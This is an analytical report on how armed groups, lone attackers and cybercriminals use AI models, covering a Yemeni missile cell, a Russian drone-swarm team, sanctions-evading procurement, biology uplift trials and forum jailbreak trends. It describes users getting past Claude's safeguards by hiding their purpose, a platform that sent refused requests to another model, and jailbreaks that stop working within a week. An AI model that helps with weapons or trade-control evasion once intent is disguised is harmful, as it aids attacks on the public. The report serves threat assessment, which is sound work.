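Some armed groups have land, workshops and weapons, so they can use AI in ways that a hacking crew cannot. The clearest known case is a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for missiles. Anthropic, which tracks the cell as GTG-87001, found it working on three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

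The members used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but others got through because the members hid what the software was for.

The cell test-fired the guided rocket, apparently without success. Within hours, its members went back to Claude for help working out why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever deployed a working weapon and reports no test of the two larger missiles. It banned the accounts and shared information with outside partners. But by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude, so it kept some of what it had gained.

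### Who was behind the cell?

Anthropic does not name a group. The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement, control northern Yemen. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* treats the context as clearly pointing to them, and CNN draws the same conclusion more cautiously.

In *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026), Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources for its weapons, since it had modern production of its own. Al-Assad is not a neutral witness, but the Houthis do already have many missiles and drones. If the cell belonged to them, it could presumably have asked for help from people who had built such weapons before. In that case, Claude may have saved the cell months rather than given it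 something it couldn't have obtained otherwise.

Iran's role would matter too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that state sponsors worry about escalation and may not want their partners to develop capabilities the sponsors did not plan for. A group that can write its own guidance software depends less on its sponsor's engineers and is therefore harder to restrain. This is conjecture in the Yemeni case, because nothing public shows that Iran had refused the cell anything.

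### One missing role

Anthropic says that in all four cases where users built or designed weapons with Claude, the users already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. The Yemeni cell had a rocket, a place to fire it and enough expertise to direct the software work, so AI filled one gap in an otherwise fairly complete team.

GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an analysis by Akash Shah, argues that the cell used AI to make up for a shortage of trained software engineers, a common weakness of nonstate groups. This is plausible, but Anthropic establishes only that Claude did engineers' work and does not say whether the cell had tried to recruit any. Shah also describes the cell as the first publicly documented case, at this scale, of a nonstate group replacing an engineering team with a commercial AI agent to improve ballistic missiles' precision and range. The cell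 was trying to make those improvements, but no missile is known to have become more accurate or to have flown farther as a result.

How much a group gains from filling one gap depends on how well it can do everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of getting the guidance software right from 10% to 50%. An armed group with a 40% chance of managing all the other steps goes from a 4% chance of a working missile to 20%. A few students with a 0.1% chance of managing the other steps go from 0.01% to 0.05%. Both chances rise fivefold, but the armed group's rises by 16 percentage points and the students' by 0.04.

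AI may also help a group learn from failed tests. Each test uses up a rocket and could reveal the launch site to an enemy. A group that can question something like an expert within hours of a failure may need fewer tests. Anthropic does not report what caused the failure in the Yemeni case or whether the members found the cause, so it is unclear how much AI helped.

In early 2024 Brookings expected armed groups to use chatbots as an improved search engine, for example to find instructions for ambushes or homemade weapons. According to CSIS, Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. He could have found some of this information on YouTube without AI. The Yemeni cell used AI to do the work of staff, which is a bigger change than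 looking things up faster.

The failed test is also a poor guide to what the next cell could do. The Yemeni cell did not use Anthropic's most capable models, and the company's new evaluations show models steadily improving at simulated weapons-development tasks.

### A freelance drone team in Russia

A team in Russia used Claude Code to build software for a swarm of explosive drones. Anthropic, which tracks the team as GTG-27005, thinks its members were probably freelancers who did both civilian and military work, rather than part of the Russian state. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to them were used only for ordinary freelance jobs.

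The members designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. They trained the recognition software on footage of fighting in Ukraine, with Russian equipment marked as friendly, and repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region for demonstration strikes. Claude helped write the software, and a smaller model on board the drones would have helped select targets.

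Like the Yemeni cell, the team had hardware. It tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew. The project began in mid-May 2026 and Anthropic's report covers activity only up to August, so the team did all this in three and a half months at most. It is hard to say how much Claude sped up the work without comparing it to a similar project done by hand.

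Shah sees the two cases as signs of a pattern in which unrelated nonstate groups use commercial AI to make up for a lack of specialists. The Russian team fits this pattern less well than the Yemeni cell, because its members were themselves specialists with ties to a regional university. AI probably helped them cover more fields than a small team normally could, much as it gave the students in Changsha the equivalent of a large staff. The two cases are also weak evidence of how many such groups exist, since a company chose them because they were notable.

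The team claimed to have money from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two other Russian bodies that fund technology, which Anthropic could not verify. If the claim is true, the freelancers were closer to defence contractors than to an independent armed group, and had a possible buyer for anything that worked.

### How closely do criminals and terrorists work together?

Neither weapons team is known to have supported itself through crime. Groups that do so and also commit political violence can use AI for more kinds of work, including fraud, smuggling and propaganda. The number of such groups depends partly on what counts as a link between crime and terrorism.

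Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) concludes that structural relationships between criminal networks and terrorists "did not appear widespread" in the EU in 2025. Some terrorists sometimes worked with criminals, for example to launder money or traffic weapons and drugs. Europol also found that terrorists and criminals use similar methods and tools and can recruit from the same pools.

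The European Commission's counter-terrorism plan *ProtectEU* (February 2026) refers to "increasing links between terrorism and other crime areas". Both statements can be true, since links can increase and still be uncommon. Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm* criticises Europol for giving too little attention to terrorism by states, including the ties between terrorists, secret services and criminal groups.

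Europol describes some of those ties. It reports signs that Iranian actors and their proxies were involved in a series of incidents in several EU countries in 2026, partly through criminal networks. It also warns that people who commit terrorist offences on behalf of a hostile power may not know the larger aim. In such arrangements, a state or its partner pays criminals to do political work, rather than using crime to fund the cause.

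The Com, a loose network of online communities, mixes crime and violence in another way. Some of its members carry out ransomware attacks, others blackmail victims who are mostly underage girls, and others commit arson, stabbings or murders. Canada listed two of its subgroups, 764 and the Maniacs Murder Cult, as terrorist organisations in December 2025. Europol says that status and recognition often drive members and that no single ideology dominates. More income from AI-assisted extortion would not necessarily lead such people to commit more violence, because they are often not short of money for a cause and may have no cause at all.

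### Money

CSIS expects AI to help terrorists raise money mainly through fraud, such as fake charities, invented humanitarian appeals and forged documents. It gives no example of a terrorist group that has raised money this way.

Europol's evidence from 2025 shows that terrorists in the EU got money from salaries, donations, crowdfunding, event fees, theft, illegal goods and fraudulent charities, among other sources. Europol lists propaganda, recruitment and research for attacks as ways terrorists misused AI, but does not list fundraising. Such use could easily go unnoticed, though, because an appeal written by a chatbot looks much like any other.

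Of the 486 people arrested for terrorism-related offences in the EU in 2025, police suspected at least 23 of financing terrorism and 97 of spreading propaganda. The difference is partly because propagandists want an audience, which makes them easier to detect than financiers.

Even with the same AI tools, a terrorist group would probably earn less from fraud than a professional gang. CSIS notes that terrorist groups generally lack such a gang's technical expertise, discipline and specialised staff. Europol's 2026 cybercrime assessment, by contrast, identifies AI as one of the main reasons digital threats are growing in scale and sophistication, according to Digital Watch's *Europol’s IOCTA 2026 shows growing cyber threats across Europe’s digital landscape*.

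AI's help to criminals is best documented in **extortion**, but the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and the other extortionists in Anthropic's reports have no known link to terrorism. FunkSec had a political cause and earned little. An armed group that already collects "taxes" from shopkeepers may also gain little from AI, because its threats rely on gunmen the victims know.

**Laundering** is similar. Terrorists move money through cryptocurrency and online games, but also through cash couriers and *hawala*, an informal system in which brokers pay out money on each other's behalf. Europol says some hawala brokers have added online services, but it does not report any use of AI. Cash couriers have little need for AI.

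### Procurement

The best evidence on AI and procurement comes from a buyer with much better connections than most armed groups. Anthropic describes GTG-27006, a Russian procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses. These included German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers made for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew.

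Claude helped the manager find middlemen in China and Hong Kong, draft enquiries that hid who would use the goods, and write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls. Claude and other software also took over much of the office work, such as collecting prices and supplier links for about 40 items per tender. Anthropic says this kind of misuse is especially hard to spot because each request looks like ordinary business.

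An armed group could use the same help to find suppliers, compare prices and write in a language that none of its members speak. No public case from 2025 or 2026 shows a group doing this. The Moscow buyer also had things a model could not provide, including a real employer and access to Russia's state purchasing platform. A militant without a company might write an equally good email and still be unable to pay for the goods or receive them.

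Buying guns depends even less on paperwork. In September 2025 Austrian authorities found a cache of five pistols and ten magazines, which Europol links to a man with close ties to the leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. The next month German police arrested three suspected Hamas members, whom they accused of obtaining firearms and ammunition for attacks on Jewish or Israeli institutions. Europol mentions no AI in either case. People had to get, move and hide the weapons, and any of those steps could lead to arrest.

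### Propaganda and recruitment

Terrorist organisations' use of AI is much better documented in propaganda. CSIS says Islamic State's branch in Khorasan, a region centred on Afghanistan, has reportedly trained its media staff in AI since 2023. After an attack in the Afghan city of Bamiyan in May 2024, an AI-generated newsreader presented the news in a video. At least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has reportedly held workshops on AI-made images and produced a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits.

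By 2025, Europol was describing such use as a general practice. Extremists used AI to make and edit images, audio and video, and ran chatbots to spread propaganda and attract recruits. Much of the output was hateful but legal, partly because commercial tools block requests for more explicit material. Some users shared ways to get around these restrictions.

Propaganda once required translators, presenters and editors, and a presenter whose face or voice appears in a video can be identified and caught. An AI-generated presenter removes that danger, and automatic translation lets a small media team reach supporters in many countries. AI is therefore more useful to a hunted group than to a legal political party, which can hire a translator openly.

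More propaganda does not always bring more recruits. CSIS points out that many people who see extremist material reject it, and that social media companies have far more expertise in removing it than terrorist groups have in evading removal. Recruitment also often depends on friends, relatives and personal meetings, and a criminal group that promises wages may find recruits without any propaganda. The number of AI-made videos is therefore a poor measure of uplift unless there is evidence that the videos brought in more members or money.

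### Does crime pay for political violence?

Hybrid groups might seem to gain the most from AI because they can use crime to fund ideological violence. A political group that wants to cause great harm may lack the money, and an extortion gang has little reason to spend its money on attacking a train station. A hybrid group could use the added income from AI-assisted fraud to carry out more violence.

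This works only if AI raises the group's income, the group spends the increase on violence, and a lack of money was limiting the violence. For example, a hypothetical group that earns $1 million a year from fraud and spends a fifth of it on attacks that cost $20,000 each can afford ten attacks a year. If AI raises its income to $1.5 million, it can afford 15. But if it has only enough trained and trusted people for ten, it will still carry out ten and use the extra $100,000 for something else.

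The evidence that AI raises a hybrid group's income is weak. The nearest example of crime funding a cause is GhostSec, which said it had stopped selling ransomware once it had raised enough money for its hacktivism. GhostSec is not known to have used AI, and it was funding hacking rather than bombs.

Extra income can also change a group's aims, and Makarenko's continuum allows for political groups that end up caring only about profit. AI-assisted crime might make a group moving in that direction richer without leading to more political violence, though the group could still kill people to protect its business.

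Money is often not what limits terrorists. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. In the EU in 2025, stabbing was the most common method, used in 15 of the 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks. More money would make very little difference to an attacker with a knife. The argument is more convincing for armed groups that pay fighters, hold territory or try to build missiles, because they have costs every month.

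### Failure, distrust and police attention

CSIS argues that most terrorists are conservative about technology because failure does them so much harm. A new kind of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it may expose members to surveillance. Guns and ordinary bombs are cheap and reliable, so a commander has little reason to replace them with experimental weapons. CSIS therefore expects AI to bring many small improvements, with the greatest effects in areas such as propaganda and recruitment.

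The Yemeni cell, by contrast, tried to build some of the most demanding weapons, failed a test and went straight back to work. It operated in territory that an armed movement controlled, where a failed launch was less likely to attract the police. Simulation also let it make some mistakes in private. CSIS's argument probably holds for small groups in hiding but is weaker for organisations with territory and engineers. Those organisations also adopt other technology. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, uses drones and precision-guided weapons, and in 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab.

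AI does not remove the risks that terrorists and criminals take by working together. A smuggler who sells to anyone may also sell information to the police. Criminals who work with terrorists risk attracting counter-terrorism investigators, who may have more money and wider powers than an ordinary drugs squad. These risks may help explain why Europol found occasional cooperation rather than lasting partnerships, though Europol does not give them as the cause.

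A political group that uses a commercial model instead of a criminal partner still has to trust the company that runs the model. Anthropic discovered the Yemeni cell through its own investigation and passed on what it knew. Ordinary online research carries a similar risk. In September 2025, internet searches about making explosives exposed two young men in Belgium who followed Islamic State's ideology and planned to attack a public figure.

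Using a downloaded model avoids the company's monitoring. On 26 May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. People could put questions to any of these models without being reported, but they could not use them to deliver rifles or vouch for a new recruit.

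## Violent extremists, lone attackers and biological weapons

A person who plans violence alone doesn't have to pay fighters or vet recruits, but also has nobody to give advice or approve of the plan. A chatbot can imitate an adviser and a friend. CSIS expects AI to reinforce the existing trend towards violence by lone attackers, but it predicts a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers rather than many sophisticated attacks. Untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which better information does little to fix.

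### Advisers and companions

Terrorists often find uses for a product that its designers never intended. Andrew Glazzard and two colleagues analyse this in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, using the idea of *affordance*, or what a tool lets somebody do. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA discovered that a cheap Swiss timer, sold to remind drivers about their parking meters, was reliable enough for bombs. Some tools also have *false affordances*, which are uses they seem to offer but don't.

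Chatbots can offer an attacker companionship, which search engines cannot. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot called Sarai, which he treated as his girlfriend, and a court later convicted him of treason. Glazzard and his colleagues mention no technical help from Sarai. If the chatbot made a difference, it did so by keeping him company while he made up his mind. A human friend might have called the police, but nobody can know whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai.

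The main suspect in the Delhi bombing allegedly took lessons in making a rocket bomb from YouTube and ChatGPT. The allegation reportedly comes from a charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026. ChatGPT seems to have replaced a search engine or improved on one. CSIS does not say that the Delhi bomb was a rocket, so the lessons may have had no effect on the attack. The suspect may also have had human advisers, given his links to al-Qaeda.

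There is no good evidence that AI changed the outcome in either case. Like CSIS, CTC Sentinel argues that terrorists prefer cheap and familiar methods of attack, but it adds that they adopt new communication technology early, as they did with television and social media. It found limited evidence that AI had made terrorists much more capable. That conclusion is more convincing for individuals than for groups with engineers and territory, which now need an exception because Anthropic disclosed the missile cell in Yemen four months after the article was written.

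AI could still increase harm from lone attackers by leading more people to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people are seriously considering an attack and ten go ahead. If agreeable chatbots persuaded two more, attacks would rise by a fifth without any attacker becoming more competent. If other chatbots talked three of those twelve out of it, the number would fall to nine. There is little evidence about the size of either effect. Glazzard and his colleagues point out that researchers have yet to show how anyone could automate the messy process of becoming a terrorist.

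Talking to a chatbot can also leave evidence that can be used in court. If the attacker uses a downloaded model, police can still search the computer.

### Biological weapons and the case of Aum Shinrikyo

Very few people want to kill on a huge scale, but one who managed it could do more harm than all the other attackers in this comparison. CSIS says most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in biological weapons for mass killing. An outbreak is hard to control, and even very violent groups have supporters they do not want to infect.

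CSIS worries more about cults and individuals who have no supporters to lose. The FBI now uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes mainly because they hate society and want it to collapse. They might accept a weapon that kills indiscriminately, but most of them presumably have no laboratory and have never worked in one.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had the intent, the money and, as CSIS notes, numerous scientists and engineers. It killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its earlier attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone.

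Some of Aum's obstacles were gaps in knowledge. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, a mistake a good adviser might have noticed. Other obstacles came from a lack of practical skill. The cult had to grow biological material reliably in its own facilities and spread it outdoors, and its spraying equipment worked badly. Its scientists did not solve these problems, perhaps because few had done this kind of work before.

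According to CTC Sentinel, al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and may have developed workable chemical devices, but it has never demonstrated a serious ability to use such weapons.

CSIS lists laboratories, materials, safety procedures and *tacit knowledge* among the remaining barriers to biological weapons. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A model can supply written knowledge. To test whether it can also replace tacit knowledge, researchers can give beginners safer tasks that resemble parts of a dangerous project.

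### Trials with novices

The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

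The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks represented the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

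*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees had about three days to make a common laboratory bacterium produce a precursor of insulin. None had experience of such work. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. An expert helped anyone who got stuck.

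Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks from eight sets of biology problems. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to work with or without models, usually on one task each. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions.

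| Study | Setting | People | Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | 153 | Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | 153 | Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory | 10 | Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer | 57 | Average accuracy | About 17% | About 5% |

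### Large gains on a computer

Models clearly helped with the computer tasks. Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores for four problem sets, and novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of them.

Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as novices without them. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so the figure overstates the gain in accuracy.

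The same problem affects a result from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". If, hypothetically, 40% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 76% of the group with models had succeeded, which is less than double.

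One of Zhang and colleagues' tests suggests that AI may help novices partly by acting as a much better search engine. In a long virology task, novices without models scored 58% and those with models 53%, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they think this meant participants had to understand the right source but not search for it. The test had other flaws, though. For example, the participants' instructions were missing a required section.

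The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices asked the wrong questions or distrusted good answers, so someone more skilled with AI could probably have gained more.

### Small gains in the laboratory

The laboratory results are much weaker. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four people with AI models and five without completed the core tasks. At Los Alamos, the AI group led by two people at the first attempt, but chance alone would give it a lead that large about a quarter of the time.

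Models did help people get further. In the larger trial, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Those in the AI group who grew cells successfully also did so sooner, by an estimated average of about six days. An analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

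Because gains multiply along a chain of steps, three tasks with a 1.4-fold gain each should raise a beginner's overall chance almost threefold. Yet the same analysis estimated only a 1.3-fold gain for the three core tasks together. This could be because the tasks were not equally hard, and a single difficult step can cancel out help with all the others. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

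In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Respondents greatly overestimated how many participants would complete the core tasks, predicting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result is therefore only weak evidence against a moderate gain for novices in mid-2025, though it is good evidence against a huge one.

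### Why novices struggled

Beginners find it hard to tell when a model is wrong. While designing the Los Alamos pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. This is a false affordance, in Glazzard and his colleagues' sense, because the model seemed to offer expert guidance but did not. An experienced biologist would have ignored the advice, but a beginner might spend an hour looking for the button.

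Text is also a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups in the larger trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think less of them, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Heavy users were no more successful at growing cells than light users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

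Anthropic has seen a similar gap between planning and doing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues describe the tests behind these ratios as covering the acquisition of biological weapons. Anthropic's eight-person laboratory trial found no evidence of uplift.

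The evidence is mixed. Transformer reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI says it hopes to publish more of this research, but until it does, outsiders cannot tell how many of those novices would have succeeded with the internet alone.

### How much the trials say about real attackers

Real attackers would face problems that these trials left out. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, materials and safety training, and they assigned separate tasks rather than a complete project. An attacker would have to arrange everything without attracting attention. But a determined attacker could also spend more than eight weeks, recruit someone with experience or become better at using AI.

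One of the trial's organisers says, in an account published by the AI evaluator METR (2026), that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI would do in the real world. The study still established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

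By late 2026, the models in all three studies were far behind the best available. Anthropic says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models. This statement is about experts and does not mean that novices can now do the laboratory work.

A newer trial is too small to settle what has changed. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus, using either the AI company's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. But the trial compared the two models with each other, so the results cannot show how much either one adds to an internet search. One participant's result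 was also very different from the rest, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Five cases involving working scientists

The people in Anthropic's five biological cases of September 2026 already had the training that the novices lacked. All were working scientists, and several had state funding or links to state institutions. Anthropic does "not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

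| Research | What Claude did | How far safeguards limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, under a state-sponsored grant | Edited later research documents | Blocked the requests for help with the grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and write up results | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune evasion by orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
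| A catalogue of animal venoms, in a state-supported programme | Helped build the catalogue and a system for designing new molecules | Largely did not interfere |
| Redesigning toxins, in a national programme | Helped with the computer work and progress reports | Largely did not interfere |

All five projects were *dual-use*, meaning that the same results could help or harm people. The orthopoxvirus study, for example, aimed to identify genes that help the viruses evade the immune system. Scientists could use that knowledge to weaken a virus or to preserve its ability to cause disease. The venom project's stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but its catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse.

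The chikungunya case worried Anthropic partly because the experiments were to happen at a military institute, although the application described civilian researchers. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. The platform's developers also set it up to use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

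Claude's contribution varied widely. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher received limited, mostly clerical help over several weeks and thousands of messages. Claude saved an expert far more time by drafting a grant application in an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. But the draft was still only a proposal, which the applicant might have written in a few weeks without AI. Anthropic does not estimate how much faster any of the five projects went.

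These scientists already knew how to handle cells, so the main obstacle in the novice trials hardly applied to them. The bird flu group probably had virus samples, and the orthopoxvirus application described high-containment facilities. A model that saves such people time could speed up both medical and dangerous research. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. In 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

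### When users reveal their intentions

Anthropic thinks that a user who openly asks a chatbot for help with a biological attack is often not very sophisticated. Capable attackers know that AI companies look for misuse, so they describe their work as vaccine research or basic science and ask questions that an honest researcher might also ask.

Some people who work on biological weapons may not know it. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If a similar programme used AI today, many of its scientists could truthfully tell a chatbot that they meant no harm.

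Anthropic's argument is plausible but limited. Open malice may suggest a lack of skill, but its absence is almost no help in identifying skilled attackers, because nearly all biologists are harmless. In an invented example, ten of the 10,000 scientists who use a model work for a weapons programme. A test that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 109 people, about 100 of them innocent.

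An unsophisticated person who announces a plan can still be dangerous with a simple weapon. Chail told a chatbot what he intended and still reached Windsor Castle with a crossbow. For such attacks, a stated intention may be the best warning available. Biological weapons demand much more skill, so the same statement from a novice is less alarming unless they also have access to a laboratory or to someone who works in one.

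Trials with experts would help show how much AI adds for people who already have laboratory skills. The comparison of past trials lists one with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, but it tested Claude 3, a model from 2024. METR's author wants researchers to start designing new expert trials now, but expects them to be much harder to run because skilled teams are difficult to recruit and it is less clear what counts as success when experts attempt something nobody has done before.

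## What ordinary cybercriminals do with AI

Most cybercriminals never appear in a company's threat report, but many talk on forums, where they sell tools, swap advice and complain about money. In the peer-reviewed paper *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used these conversations to study how cybercriminals have taken up AI. They found a lot of interest but little sign that AI had transformed cybercrime.

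### How the study worked

The conversations come from CrimeBB, a collection of posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre copies from underground and dark-web forums. It contains over 100 million posts, according to the University of Edinburgh. Some of the forums cover cybercrime in general, and others specialise in areas such as romance scams or video-game cheats. The researchers wanted to know what forum members thought of AI, whether and how they used it, and how it affected the economics of cybercrime, including whether it helped beginners get started or mostly made experienced people more productive.

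They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having a model write software from plain-language instructions. The search returned 808,526 threads. They dropped those from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Software grouped these into 122 topics, of which 11 were about AI. None of the 11 attracted more than 100 new threads in a month. The real numbers were probably higher, because in a test on six AI-themed boards the software failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic.

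The researchers then analysed 3,203 threads by hand. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and an AI model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to coding with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The model's picks alone would have been misleading because they were mostly long debates about AI coding, while the random samples had far more everyday spam and fraud. The conclusions therefore depend on two people's reading of a sample rather than a count of 100 million posts.

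### Skilled users and beginners

Up to the end of 2025, AI mostly helped forum members who could already program. They used it much as other programmers do, to fix errors and write short scripts, and many of their success stories were about day jobs or hobbies rather than crime. Several said that users need to understand code to notice the model's mistakes. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or to make malware harder to detect.

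Beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than code from a model. The scripts are cheap or free and already tested, while a model's first draft may need repairs that a beginner cannot make. When one member explained how he had adapted some malware with a chatbot, another replied that a security analyst could deal with work like that in an hour.

Beginners were also the main audience for "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. WormGPT is the best-known example. Most posts about these products asked for free access or speculated about the future, and very few described using them successfully. The apparent developers of one product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

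Interest in Dark AI declined from early 2024 as members turned to *jailbreaks*, ways of getting around a mainstream model's safeguards. From late 2024, jailbreaks became harder to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues take this as good evidence that safeguards slow beginners down, even though determined users can still bypass them. Unrestricted chatbots are still sold, however. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that the security company Sophos found could generate malware.

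Many newcomers are also looking for company, and even a chatbot that explained hacking perfectly would not give them friends, a reputation or business partners. They learn from people they want to impress, and they value belonging to a hacking community as much as the knowledge itself. One forum member objected to AI-written replies because he came for human interaction and could find a chatbot elsewhere.

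### Bots, spam and fake companions

Members adopted AI most in schemes that were already largely automated and earned very little per attempt. They used it to fill websites with articles that attract advertising money, to write e-books and to run social media bots. Varied, human-sounding text helped the bots avoid detection, because platforms look for repetition. In romance scams, members used AI for messages, pictures and cloned voices. One seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of any woman the customer chose. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work, since few people would pay for something any chatbot would make for free.

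Many of these schemes still took a lot of work, and AI was also damaging the businesses that used it. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from spam websites. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead, and that potential victims had become more suspicious. One member advised a colleague to advertise that customers would be talking to a real woman, and to charge more for it. Using more AI may therefore not bring in more money. If each spam page earns half as much as before, a spammer who uses AI to make twice as many pages earns the same total.

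The fraud findings fit Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, which summarises a report written with the Alan Turing Institute. It describes criminals' use of AI as still early but accelerating, particularly in areas such as financial crime.

### Attacks for hire

Long before ChatGPT, people with no technical skill could buy a cyberattack. Under *crime-as-a-service*, specialists rent out or sell what other criminals need, such as ransomware kits, stolen passwords or "booters", which knock websites offline for a fee. Hughes and colleagues compare this economy to a collection of small technology start-ups. Success depends more on organisation, marketing and administration than on programming, and most of the programming reuses old code.

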